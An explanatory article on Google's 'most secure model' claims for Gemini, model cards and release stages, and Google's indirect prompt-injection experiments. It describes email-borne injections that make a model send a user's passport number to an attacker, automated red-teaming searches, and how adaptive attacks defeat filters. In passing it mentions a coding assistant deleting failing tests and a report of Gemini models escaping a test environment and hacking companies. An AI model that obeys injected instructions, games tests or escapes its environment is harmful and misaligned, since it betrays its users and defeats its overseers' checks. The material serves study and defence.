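# Google DeepMind's "most secure model" claims for Gemini and the late publication of its model cards

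## Model cards, release stages and what "secure" means for a language model

Gemini is a family of large language models, AI systems that answer written requests with text, code or actions in other software, developed by Google's AI division, Google DeepMind. On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without publishing a report on its safety tests. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission apparently broke promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. In a statement Fortune printed later that month, a company spokesperson called any such suggestion "inaccurate". On 20 May, Google DeepMind presented Gemini 2.5 as its "most secure model family to date" in a blog post, *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025). At least 60 UK parliamentarians later accused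 Google of breaking a commitment it had signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In November 2025 the company introduced Gemini 3 as its "most secure model yet".

### The model card

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model, how they tested it and its known limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format, and eight of its nine authors gave Google addresses. The paper was a response to face-analysis and other systems already on sale whose errors came to light only once people were using them. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face, and she and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. Trained models had no standard equivalent to the datasheets that makers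 of electronic components publish on how a part performs under different test conditions.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany each released model. The record had nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors (such as demographic groups or environmental conditions), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper emphasized the quantitative results most, and called for developers to break them down by group and by combinations of groups. Its two sample cards covered a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Developers could fill in a card without revealing proprietary training techniques.

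A card of this kind has little to do with whether a chatbot could help someone build a weapon, or whether a stranger could take control of it through an email. Those concerns came later and changed what readers expect a card to cover. But from the start, Mitchell and colleagues wanted the card to be released with the model, because its readers included people deciding whether to use the model and people its mistakes might hurt.

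The format spread well beyond Google. *What's documented in AI* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model, so some people seem to respond to them when choosing a model. In *Model Cards*, Google now describes its own cards as "technical artifacts designed for developers" and adds that regulators and ordinary users may also find them useful.

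The industry uses the names for these documents loosely. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is called a "model card" in its own introduction, and Nolan and Kahn treat "safety research report", "system card" and "model card" as the same thing. The difference matters for Google's documents because some competitors put into one publication what Google splits between several.

### Model card, technical report, safety report

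The opening page of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 16 April, describes three kinds of document. The model card gives essential information: known limitations, measures against harm, and a summary of safety performance. Google publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, after the family becomes generally available. It also promised reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". The *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) likens Google's technical reports to academic papers.

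A safety report gives the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Google has published such results both as an addition to a model card and as a separate report. In the separate report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind explains how it used public literature, case studies and expert surveys to identify ways the model might help someone cause severe harm with, for example, a biological weapon. It concedes that its estimates of that harm are highly uncertain. A six-page model card has no room for this reasoning. On its frontier safety web page, Google DeepMind refers readers to the safety reports for full results and to the model cards for summaries.

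Some models do not get their own safety report. Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* relies on tests of Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Flash is less capable, and Google made the same argument for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The argument is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, which can be expected to grow with general ability, but not for attacks on the model. A smaller model may well be easier to trick than a larger one, and tests of the larger model would not reveal this.

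Gemini 2.0 Pro has no model card. In a footnote to *Model cards*, its index of the cards, Google DeepMind says it released the model "as an experimental model only". This explains the missing card only if an experimental release does not count as a full release.

### Experimental, preview and general availability

Google releases a model first as an experimental version, then as a preview, and then as a stable version, which it calls "general availability" in its model cards. These labels mostly describe how much developers can depend on the model.

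When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, Google told developers that experimental models were "available for all users" but not for production use, meaning live products that customers rely on. Google could swap one experimental model for another without notice and did not guarantee that any of them would become stable. In its current documentation, Google says developers may use preview models in production. Google usually enables billing for previews, may set tighter limits on the number of requests, and gives at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing them. Stable models usually do not change. Google Cloud, the company's arm for business customers, defines a stable model as a publicly released version that it supports for production use.

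Gemini 2.5 Pro moved quickly through the early release stages. According to a copy of its changelog, Google released it as "public experimental" on 25 March 2025 and as a "public preview" with billing on 4 April, while people on the free tier could keep using the experimental version. Both versions have the same date, 03-25, in their technical names, which suggests that the move to preview changed the commercial terms more than the model.

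TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported that Google considered Gemini 2.5 Pro an experimental release and planned to publish its card later. This approach has some merit, because an early stage with low limits and a warning against building products on the model exposes fewer people, and Google can quickly replace the model if something goes wrong. But the public can use the model at all three stages. Someone who wants harmful instructions can ask an experimental model as easily as a stable one, and the warning about production use won't deter them.

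Some models never reach general availability. In its October 2026 model list, Google shows Gemini 3 Pro only as a preview that it has shut down. Google did not wait for general availability to publish that model's card, which its index dates 18 November 2025. If it had waited, the model would have had no documents while it was available.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

The tests behind a safety report follow Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks. The first version dates from May 2024. Version 2.0 (February 2025) was in force when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and version 3.1 (April 2026) is the latest. The policy sets Critical Capability Levels, thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. In version 3.1 they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful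 manipulation, and the automation of AI research. For instance, a model reaches one level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough with such weapons to cause severe additional expected harm.

Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before the first external deployment, though it may skip this in low-risk cases, such as deployment to a small group of trusted testers. It also runs early warning evaluations, with alert thresholds meant to flag a model that may reach a level before the next full assessment. Google can still release a model that has reached a level, but it must apply safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for internal review. Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

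Such policies are now common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, counts twelve developers that have one. The usual complaint is that developers mostly check their own work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judges the latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

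None of the Critical Capability Levels concerns whether an outsider can take control of a model while it works for someone else. In the framework, "security" mostly means preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A model could stay below every level, with its weights well protected, and still follow instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

### Four properties behind one word

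"Secure" and "safe" can refer to at least four properties of a model, and a good result on one says little about the rest.

Google's May 2025 claim was about resistance to hijacking. Suppose a woman regularly asks Gemini to summarise her unread email. An attacker who guesses this sends her a message containing an instruction to forward her private mail to him. Gemini fetches the unread messages, including his, and processes their text. If the attack works, the model calls the email tool a second time and forwards her private mail to him, even though she only asked for her usual summary.

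In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page, so that the model obeys the attacker. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, say this weakness exists because current models do not perfectly distinguish instructions, which they should trust, from data, which they should not. The researchers count an attempt as successful only if the model's output contains the tool call the attacker wanted, in the correct format and with the private data in it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Since the attacker does not know the private data in advance, the attack text must work across many users and many secrets. The researchers worry most about such texts because an attacker can write one cheaply and use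 it against many people.

Resistance to misuse concerns harm that the user intends. For example, a man might ask a chatbot how to put spyware on his former partner's phone, get a refusal, and ask again, claiming to be writing a thriller. If the chatbot then tells him how, he has carried out a jailbreak, an attack in which the user gets around the model's safety mechanisms. The victim is a third person, whereas in the email case it was the user.

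A model may also be harmless because it lacks skill. A weak model asked to break into a hospital's network may comply immediately but write code that does nothing. Such a model isn't very dangerous, even though it has no resistance to misuse. The Critical Capability Levels are mainly there to check whether a model lacks dangerous capabilities.

Alignment means that the model pursues what it is meant to pursue. It can fail without an attacker or a malicious request, as when a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a program that fails its tests and the assistant deletes the tests.

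Safety and security overlap somewhat. Shi and colleagues define safety as keeping a model's output in line with its developer's values and free of harmful content, and security as protection against deliberate manipulation. They give the example of a battery, where safety concerns how often it fails dramatically and security concerns how easily someone can make it fail from a distance. On these definitions, a jailbreak is an attack on security that aims to defeat safety. They also allow that the adversary could be the model itself, if it is misaligned.

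Google's public wording further blurs the distinctions between security, misuse and alignment. Google's *Advancing AI safely and responsibly* puts work against indirect prompt injection under a heading about protection against misuse, although the user whose email contains the injection is not misusing the model. In an update on responsible AI, Google (2026) describes training models to be "aligned with our content safety policies", which is closer to resistance to misuse than to alignment. Google DeepMind says that its framework keeps models "aligned with human values", which is a broad claim for a policy about severe risks. By contrast, xAI assesses malicious use, loss of control and dual-use capabilities under separate headings.

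### How one property can improve while another worsens

Much of the tension comes from instruction following, which developers work hard to improve. Shi and colleagues found that models with better instruction following were in some cases easier to attack. A model that carries out instructions faithfully may also carry out the attacker's. Conversely, a model too weak to carry out an injected instruction can look secure in a test. Training against harmful content does not help much either, because a request to forward some emails contains nothing offensive, and even a model that always refuses harmful requests might comply.

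Google's figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash show a related trade-off. Compared with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the generally available version improved by 33.5% on following instructions while remaining safe, but violations in automated content safety tests rose by 8.7% for text and 12.9% for answers about images. These are absolute changes, and Google does not give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how common violations were in either model. Google reviewed the flagged answers by hand and reported that the added violations were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, mostly sexual or hateful material that users had explicitly requested, often for fiction. Separate tests by staff outside the development team found similar safety performance in the two models.

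That review makes the rise less alarming, if Google's account of it is accurate. The rise can also be consistent with Google's description of the Gemini 2.5 family, which includes Flash, as its most secure. The content tests measured what the model writes when a user asks for it, while the security claim concerned attackers who come in through the user's data. Better instruction following does not have to reduce content safety. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card of April 2025, Google reported gains in both over Gemini 1.5 Pro.

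Growing capability can offset the security gained from better refusals. Suppose a new model refuses harmful requests more reliably than the last one but knows far more about breaking into networks. Fewer jailbreaks would succeed, but each success would be more useful to the attacker. Google DeepMind's August 2026 model card, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, still mentioned the company's work on jailbreak resistance under known limitations.

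No developer can currently prove that a large model is secure in the strict sense. Shi and colleagues point out that formal guarantees about worst-case behaviour exist only for small models in toy settings. A defence usually only makes an attack harder and more expensive. "Most secure" therefore means more secure than Google's earlier models, and a model that fits this description could still be fairly easy to break.

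## What Google's launch posts claimed, from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

### March 2025: "most intelligent"

Google made no claim about security when it introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it Google's "most intelligent AI model" and supported this with test scores. The model ranked first on LMArena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer. It scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from hundreds of specialists, and 63.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of coding ability. Charts compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

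In the launch post, Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, asked for feedback on the model's abilities, "all with the goal of making our AI more helpful". He did not mention safety tests, known risks or a model card. Google updated the post a day later, but only to add results from another capability benchmark.

The missing safety report did not contradict anything in this post, and someone who read only the post would not have known to expect one.

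### May 2025: "our most secure model family to date"

Eight weeks later, on 20 May, Google made the security claim in both the Google DeepMind post on security safeguards and Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a product update for developers with a short passage headed "Better security". In almost the same sentence in each post, Google wrote that its new methods had "helped significantly increase Gemini's protection rate against indirect prompt injection attacks" while the model was using tools, "making Gemini 2.5 our most secure model family to date".

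The word "making" shows that Google inferred the family was its most secure because it had improved against one kind of attack. The inference works if "secure" means resistance to that attack, or if Gemini 2.5 was at least as good as earlier models in every other respect. Google gave no evidence for the second condition in either post. The first meaning of "secure" is natural in the Google DeepMind post, which is entirely about indirect prompt injection. It is less natural in the product update, where Google wrote of "security threats, like indirect prompt injections". That phrase presents the attack as one example of a larger group, and a developer could easily have thought that Google had tested the rest of the group too.

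Neither post contains a protection rate from before or after the improvement. In the product update, Google did give exact scores for capability, reporting 1415 on WebDev Arena, a coding leaderboard, and 84.0% on MMMU, a test that combines text and images. To find the security figures, readers of the update had to follow a reference to the Google DeepMind post, and from there to the white paper by Shi and colleagues.

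The product update also left out Google DeepMind's caveat that "no model is completely immune". Google's follow-up post, *Mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes the training that hardened Gemini 2.5 as one of several layers, alongside safeguards in the surrounding system and separate models that detect malicious instructions. The "most secure" claim was about the model, but the safety of a user's inbox depends on all the layers.

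Google also left unclear which versions the claim covered. In the update, it listed "advanced security safeguards" among the new capabilities for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, which suggests that earlier versions lacked at least some of them. Yet the "most secure" claim was about "Gemini 2.5", a name that includes the version people had been using since March. Google did not specify in either post whether that version had the improved protection.

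By this time Google was referring readers to model cards, and the update pointed to revised cards for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash in its passages on performance, but not in the one on security. In an early example of staged release, Google held back Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode for 2.5 Pro, to allow for "more frontier safety evaluations", and planned to give it to trusted testers first. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself had been open to the public for eight weeks.

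### November 2025: "our most secure model yet"

Google announced Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 in the post *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, wrote the opening note. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Kavukcuoglu signed the longer part, in which they called Gemini 3 "our most secure model yet" and said it had undergone the "most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date".

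They cited three improvements as support: less sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them), more resistance to prompt injection, and better protection against misuse for cyberattacks. This claim is much broader than the one in May. Of the three, only prompt injection appeared in the May claim, which specified "indirect" prompt injection. Misuse by the user is a separate problem, and sycophancy involves no attacker, so reducing it improves a model without making it harder to break into.

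The two "most secure" claims therefore don't use the same measure. If resistance to indirect prompt injection made Gemini 2.5 the most secure family, Gemini 3 had to resist it better to be more secure, and Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu did claim "increased resistance to prompt injections". But they gave no figures for any of the three improvements and didn't say which model they were comparing Gemini 3 with. It was probably Gemini 2.5 Pro, since they used that model for comparison elsewhere in the post, with exact scores.

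The claim about evaluations differs because it describes how much testing Google did, not how the model performed. According to the post, Google also gave early access to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, and obtained "independent assessments" from Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu did not report what any of these organisations found, but referred readers to the Gemini 3 model card for more information.

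Still, this was a real change from March. The launch post now had a section on safety, named outside testers and pointed to a model card where readers could look for the evidence.

The stakes for users had also risen. Pichai noted that this was the first time Google had put a new Gemini model into its search engine on the day of release. Subscribers to its most expensive plan, Google AI Ultra, could let Gemini organise their Gmail inbox, which is the sort of task that indirect prompt injection exploits. The "most secure" claim covered at most the share of attacks that succeed, and even if that share falls, the total number of successful attacks may still rise if more people connect Gemini to their email.

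As in May, Google kept Deep Think back for a few weeks of further safety evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro went out the same day.

### 2026: a narrower superlative and a slower release

According to Mynavi News' *Google、次世代フロンティアAIモデル「Gemini 4 Argon」発表 100万トークン出力に対応* (2026), Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash at its I/O conference in May 2026 and announced that Gemini 3.5 Pro, already in use inside the company, would follow in June. Pro did not appear in June, and in July Google confirmed only that it was still testing the model. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* concluded that the company had chosen to concentrate on Gemini 4 instead. A comparison of flagship launches therefore goes from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 Argon.

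Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence, "rolling out soon". *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Google called Argon its most resilient model yet against indirect prompt injection. This claim is narrower than the earlier "most secure model" claim and closer to what the May 2025 evidence covered. It is also clearer because it specifies the type of attack.

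The safeguards covered four areas, which were prompt injection, misuse, misalignment and the isolation of the environments in which the model runs. Google said that internal and external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tested the defences against misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Much of the announcement explained why most people could not use the model yet. "Safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach," Kavukcuoglu wrote, as quoted in BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. The first users were cyber defenders in the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners access to Google's strongest models for cybersecurity. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access to models. The Indian Express'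 *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model* quoted the company as saying it would gather feedback "as we iterate on guardrails" before opening the model to developers, businesses and consumers.

In November 2025, Google presented its testing as a reason to trust a model already on sale. In September 2026, it said the safeguards still needed work. The later statement was more modest, and it told customers more about the risks of a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

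The trusted defenders, however, received a version with fewer protections. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Kavukcuoglu as writing that Google would give it to them and to its own teams "without cyber guardrails" so that they could use its full abilities. Google relied on its choice of users, not on the model's refusals, to prevent misuse by this group. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists trusted access among the mitigations. The phrase "most secure model" does not fit this arrangement well, since the same model refuses a request from one person and carries it out for another.

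After a short restricted phase, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers" on 13 October, in a second post titled *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google published a separate post on safety the same day, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The model's documents were a 14-page card and the 217-page safety and security report, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had launched without either kind of document.

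### Rivals appear in the capability claims only

Google compared its models with competitors' when it wrote about ability. When it wrote about security, it compared them with its own.

| Announcement | Claim about ability | Claim about security |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | First on LMArena "by a significant margin" | None |
| Gemini 2.5 update, 20 May 2025 | "World-leading model" on two public leaderboards | "Our most secure model family to date" |
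| Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | "Best model in the world for multimodal understanding" | "Our most secure model yet" |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September 2026 | Joint first on CWE-bench v1, a test of repairing software vulnerabilities | Google's most resilient model yet against indirect prompt injection |

Google has a decent excuse for not comparing its models' security with that of rivals. It can attack two of its own models under the same conditions, with full knowledge of how each works. It cannot see what defences a competitor has placed around a model, so a comparison might measure those defences rather than the model. But Google did publish comparisons with rivals' coding scores, which also depend on the software around the model.

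Google's "most secure yet" claim is weak because it compares a model only with Google's own earlier ones, and most developers expect each model to improve on the last. The claim still has some content, since a new Gemini could have been less secure than its predecessor, given what Shi and colleagues found about instruction following.

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of the model's documents, the blogger Zvi complained that Google switched its baseline between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that Argon always won, most clearly on sycophancy. For prompt injection, Google reported in its summary that Argon had outperformed Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests. Beating one Flash model does not show that Argon was the most resilient "yet", which requires a comparison with every earlier Gemini, including the larger ones. Zvi objected to how Google presented the results, but he thought Argon's resistance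 was "world class". That judgement went further than the superlative in Google's launch announcement, which didn't cover other companies' models.

Argon tied for first place on CWE-bench at 68% with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7. The test measures whether a model can repair flaws in other people's software, so a high score is not evidence that the model resists injection. Hindustan Times reported the result under the heading of cybersecurity, and it is easy to mistake for a claim about Argon's own security.

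### How news outlets repeated the claims

Press coverage of the March 2025 launch followed Google's emphasis. On launch day, SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini 2.5 Pro with chain-of-thought reasoning built-in* (2025) repeated the phrase "most intelligent" and attributed it to Google.

Two publications repeated the May 2025 security claim from a single blog post. IT Brief New Zealand quoted the research team's full sentence, which ends in "our most secure model family to date", and SecurityBrief US ran the same article, so the two reports don't independently confirm the claim.

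SecurityWeek, a security trade publication, was more careful than Google and closer to the evidence. Its article described Gemini 2.5 as "more resilient" to indirect prompt injection, the threat that Google's research addressed. It also reported the researchers' finding that the hardening was best seen as an addition to existing defences, not a replacement for them.

In 2026, outlets differed in how strongly they described Argon's resistance to injection. Kanchwala reported Google's superlative claim. Engadget wrote only that Google had designed the model to be resilient, and mentioned two sentences later that Gemini models had reportedly escaped a test environment and hacked three companies. Mynavi News listed better resistance among the measures Google was still working on before general release.

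Headlines about the Gemini 4 Argon launch focused on access rather than resilience. Kovacs (2026) put the missing guardrails in the title, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, while BOL News led with the restrictions.

### What the wording commits Google to

Taken strictly, the posts commit Google to a few comparisons. Gemini 2.5 should resist indirect prompt injection better than earlier Gemini models. Gemini 3 should resist prompt injection better than Gemini 2.5, and should be less sycophantic and harder to misuse for cyberattacks. Argon should resist indirect prompt injection better than all of them. Anyone with access to the older and newer models could check much of this by running the same attacks on both, but the test gets harder to repeat as Google withdraws old models.

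These claims compare Gemini models with earlier Gemini models, so evidence that a newer one was easier to hijack than an older one would contradict them. If a researcher hijacked Gemini 3 through a calendar invitation, Google could answer that more such invitations would have worked on Gemini 2.5. A competitor's model doing better would not contradict the claims either, because Google had never claimed to beat it.

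A customer deciding whether to let Gemini sort their email would probably take "our most secure model yet" as an assurance that doing so is safe. Google never promised that, and its own researchers had warned in May 2025 that determined attackers might still find new vulnerabilities. Only tests can show whether the newer models were in fact harder to attack, because the posts just record what Google told readers to expect.

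## Google's own prompt-injection experiments

Google published experimental evidence for the Gemini 2.5 claim in a white paper by Shi and colleagues. To measure how often a skilled attacker could hijack Gemini through a tool that reads outside data, the researchers built a framework that continuously tests past, current and future versions of the model. A claim to be the most secure "to date" needs such repeated testing because the old and new models must face the same attacks.

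### The email scenario

The test follows the pattern of the hijacked email summary. Gemini has one tool to fetch the user's latest emails and another to send email on the user's behalf. Earlier in the conversation, the user mentioned something private. In the results in Google's Gemini 2.5 technical report, this was a passport number. The attack works only if Gemini emails that number to the attacker's address.

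The users and the passport numbers were fictitious. The researchers had Gemini write conversations in which a user discusses private matters with an assistant, which gave them many test cases without exposing anyone's data.

A passport number is a convenient secret because a program can check whether the exact number appears in the outgoing email, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful enough to count. But the test would record a failed attack even if the attacker's email persuaded Gemini to give the user a false summary, or to send the passport number with one digit wrong. The success rates therefore cover only one kind of theft, and a model that resists it might still mislead its user.

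### How automated red teaming finds an attack

Writing malicious emails by hand and revising them based on Gemini's responses is slow, and the work starts over with each new model, so Google automated it. In automated red teaming, a program writes the attack text, tries it on Gemini, measures how close the attack came to working and uses the result to write a better version.

Google's technical report gives figures for three ways of running this search:

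- Actor Critic uses a second language model as the attacker. It proposes a text, receives a score for how likely Gemini was to make the desired tool call, and rewrites the text to raise the score.
- Beam Search begins with a blunt request for the private data and adds random fragments of text to the end. It keeps the fragments that make the tool call more likely and drops the others.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which other researchers had designed to make models produce forbidden content, develops several lines of attack at once and abandons the weak ones. Google adapted it to steal data. It sees Gemini's written replies but no probability scores.

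Actor Critic and Beam Search let the attacker see how close Gemini came to obeying an injected instruction, which most real attackers, such as someone emailing a stranger, cannot do. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the company made its attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is. The attacker's extra help makes a low success rate more reassuring, but a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that ordinary criminals would succeed as often.

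After the search, the researchers test its best text on 500 conversations that the search never used. They calculate the attack success rate from these conversations alone. A text that merely exploited some quirk of the conversations it was developed on would do badly on them.

The 500 conversations all test the same attack text, so they measure how widely that one text works. With a sample of this size, chance could move a rate near 50% by about four percentage points in either direction. The search may also have missed a better text, and a larger sample would not reduce that error. A low rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the model is robust or the search went badly.

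### Defences that work against a fixed list

Before changing the model itself, the researchers tested defences that a developer can put around it. Google DeepMind sorts them into two groups.

Some defenses change what the model reads. With in-context learning, the prompt includes worked examples in which an assistant ignores an injected instruction. Spotlighting marks the retrieved text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Paraphrasing rewrites the retrieved text before Gemini reads it, which may break an attack that depends on exact wording.

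Other defenses check the model's input or output. A classifier is a separate model that looks for injected instructions. In self-reflection, the model reviews its own answer for signs of manipulation. A perplexity filter rejects statistically improbable text, such as the random fragments Beam Search produces.

These defences significantly reduced the success rate of basic attacks that did not adapt to them. The researchers then ran the automated search against the defences so that it could learn to get past them. Spotlighting and self-reflection, which had worked well against the basic attacks, became much less effective. Google DeepMind concluded that testing only against fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security".

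Suppose a company collects 1,000 known malicious emails and builds a filter that stops 990 of them. The 99% success rate applies only to those 1,000 emails. An attacker can write new versions, test them on his own account until one gets through, and then send that one to everyone. The filter would still stop 99% of the emails on the company's list, but it may stop almost none of the emails the attacker sends.

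Each defence also has its own weakness that an attacker can find by searching. A perplexity filter might catch Beam Search's gibberish but pass a fluent email written by Actor Critic. Paraphrasing may destroy a carefully chosen string of characters, but a faithful paraphrase preserves the injected instruction. Self-reflection relies on the same model the attacker has deceived, so the attacker can look for text that also deceives the model when it checks itself.

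The defences are still useful if they stop published attacks, because many real attackers copy those. But results against known attacks don't measure resistance to a determined opponent, and developers shouldn't report them as if they did.

### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

The method behind the Gemini 2.5 claim was adversarial fine-tuning, which Google also calls model hardening. Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on selected examples. The automated red team generated effective injections aimed at sensitive information, and the researchers placed them in many realistic scenarios. They paired each scenario with the correct response, in which Gemini ignores the injected instruction and does what the user asked. Training on these pairs makes the correct response more likely.

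Google hoped Gemini would learn a general habit of treating instructions in an email as part of the email's content, instead of learning to recognise particular attacks. Such a habit would help against attacks with new wording, which a list of forbidden phrases can't catch.

Shi and colleagues reported that the success rate of fixed attacks fell from 92% to 18% on 1,799 prompts. The rate for adaptive attacks fell less, from an average of about 89% to 42%. They describe this second drop as 47%, which is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the rate fell by slightly more than half.

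In the fixed test, hardening stopped about four out of five of the attacks that used to work. When the attacker could adapt, hardening stopped about half of those that used to work, and the attacker still succeeded in roughly two out of five cases. Both are real improvements, but the adaptive result is more relevant to a claim about security.

Google DeepMind reports that the hardening training did not significantly affect Gemini's performance on normal tasks. The training could have made Gemini less useful, since a model that rejects every instruction in a document might refuse to follow a recipe or fill in a form. Performance on normal tasks matters because a developer could get an excellent security score by building a model that never uses its email tool.

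It is also unclear how far the training carries over to other kinds of attack. The red team produced both the training injections and the test attacks, and both targeted sensitive information. The test was still fair in that the search could start afresh against the hardened model. But a model trained to resist this type of theft should do better on a test of it than on, say, an injected instruction to delete a calendar entry.

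### Success rates by model

The May paper compared the two generations using their Flash versions, Google's smaller and faster models. Google published figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the family's flagship, in the technical report that summer, using the same kind of email test. So when Google called Gemini 2.5 its most secure "family" on 20 May, the comparison it published as support did not include the flagship.

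The table gives the attack success rates from the technical report. Each rate is for the most successful attack text, measured over 500 conversations. Google reported the Gemini 1.5 results only as differences from the newer models, so the 1.5 columns are calculated by adding those differences to the newer models' rates.

| Search method | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
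|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than 2.0 Flash against all three methods, and 2.5 Pro did better than 1.5 Pro. The differences are much too large to be chance variation among 500 conversations. The test supports Google's claim that each model improved on its older counterpart.

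TAP succeeded more often against the newer 2.0 Flash (98.4% of the time) than against 1.5 Flash (82.2%). Google's explanation was that TAP relies on creative language such as role play, and a more capable model responds to it more readily. The company attributed the lower attack success rates against Gemini 2.5 to adversarial training, which it introduced with that generation.

Google acknowledged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was less resilient than 2.5 Flash and wrote that Pro's greater capability still limited what its defences could do. Beam Search succeeded in 63.8% of conversations against Pro (319) and 4.2% against Flash (21). Actor Critic also did better against Pro. But TAP did worse against Pro, at 30.8% compared with 53.6% against Flash, so capability cannot be the whole explanation.

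If the claim meant that every 2.5 model is more secure than every earlier Gemini, this table would contradict it. Actor Critic succeeded against 2.5 Pro in 61.4% of conversations and against the older 2.0 Flash-Lite in 52.0%. Google thought Flash-Lite's lower rates against Actor Critic and TAP probably came from its limited ability, not from better resistance. That is plausible, but users benefit when private information such as a passport number isn't leaked, whatever the reason.

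Each model's highest attack success rate is a better guide to risk than its average, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. That rate fell from 98.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 53.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 99.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 63.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most capable model.

The figures measure how often attacks succeed against the model if Google's other product protections fail. The attacker in the test could also run thousands of trials and, with two of the methods, see Gemini's probabilities. The results therefore don't mean that six in ten malicious emails would have succeeded against a Gmail user in 2025.

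### What a low success rate is worth

Even a very low success rate can be a problem if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Halving the rate to 0.5% lowers that chance to about 39%. The attacker can get back to 63% by making 200 attempts instead of 100. If an attempt takes no more effort than sending an email, the extra 100 are unlikely to deter him.

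The 63% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. If an attacker sends the same text to the same person 100 times, the attempts will probably succeed or fail together, and the real chance will be lower. Attempts with different texts or on different people are closer to independent. Google's test most resembles attempts on different people, because it tries one text on many conversations. At a 4.2% success rate, the lowest in the table, an email that reached 1,000 people who then asked Gemini for a summary would yield about 42 passport numbers, provided that they had all mentioned one and nothing else stopped the attack.

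A lower success rate means the attacker needs more attempts, which cost money and give Google more chances to notice, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacker will fail.

### The layers around the model

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five protections around the hardened model. It covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Workspace, the product suite that includes Gmail and Docs.

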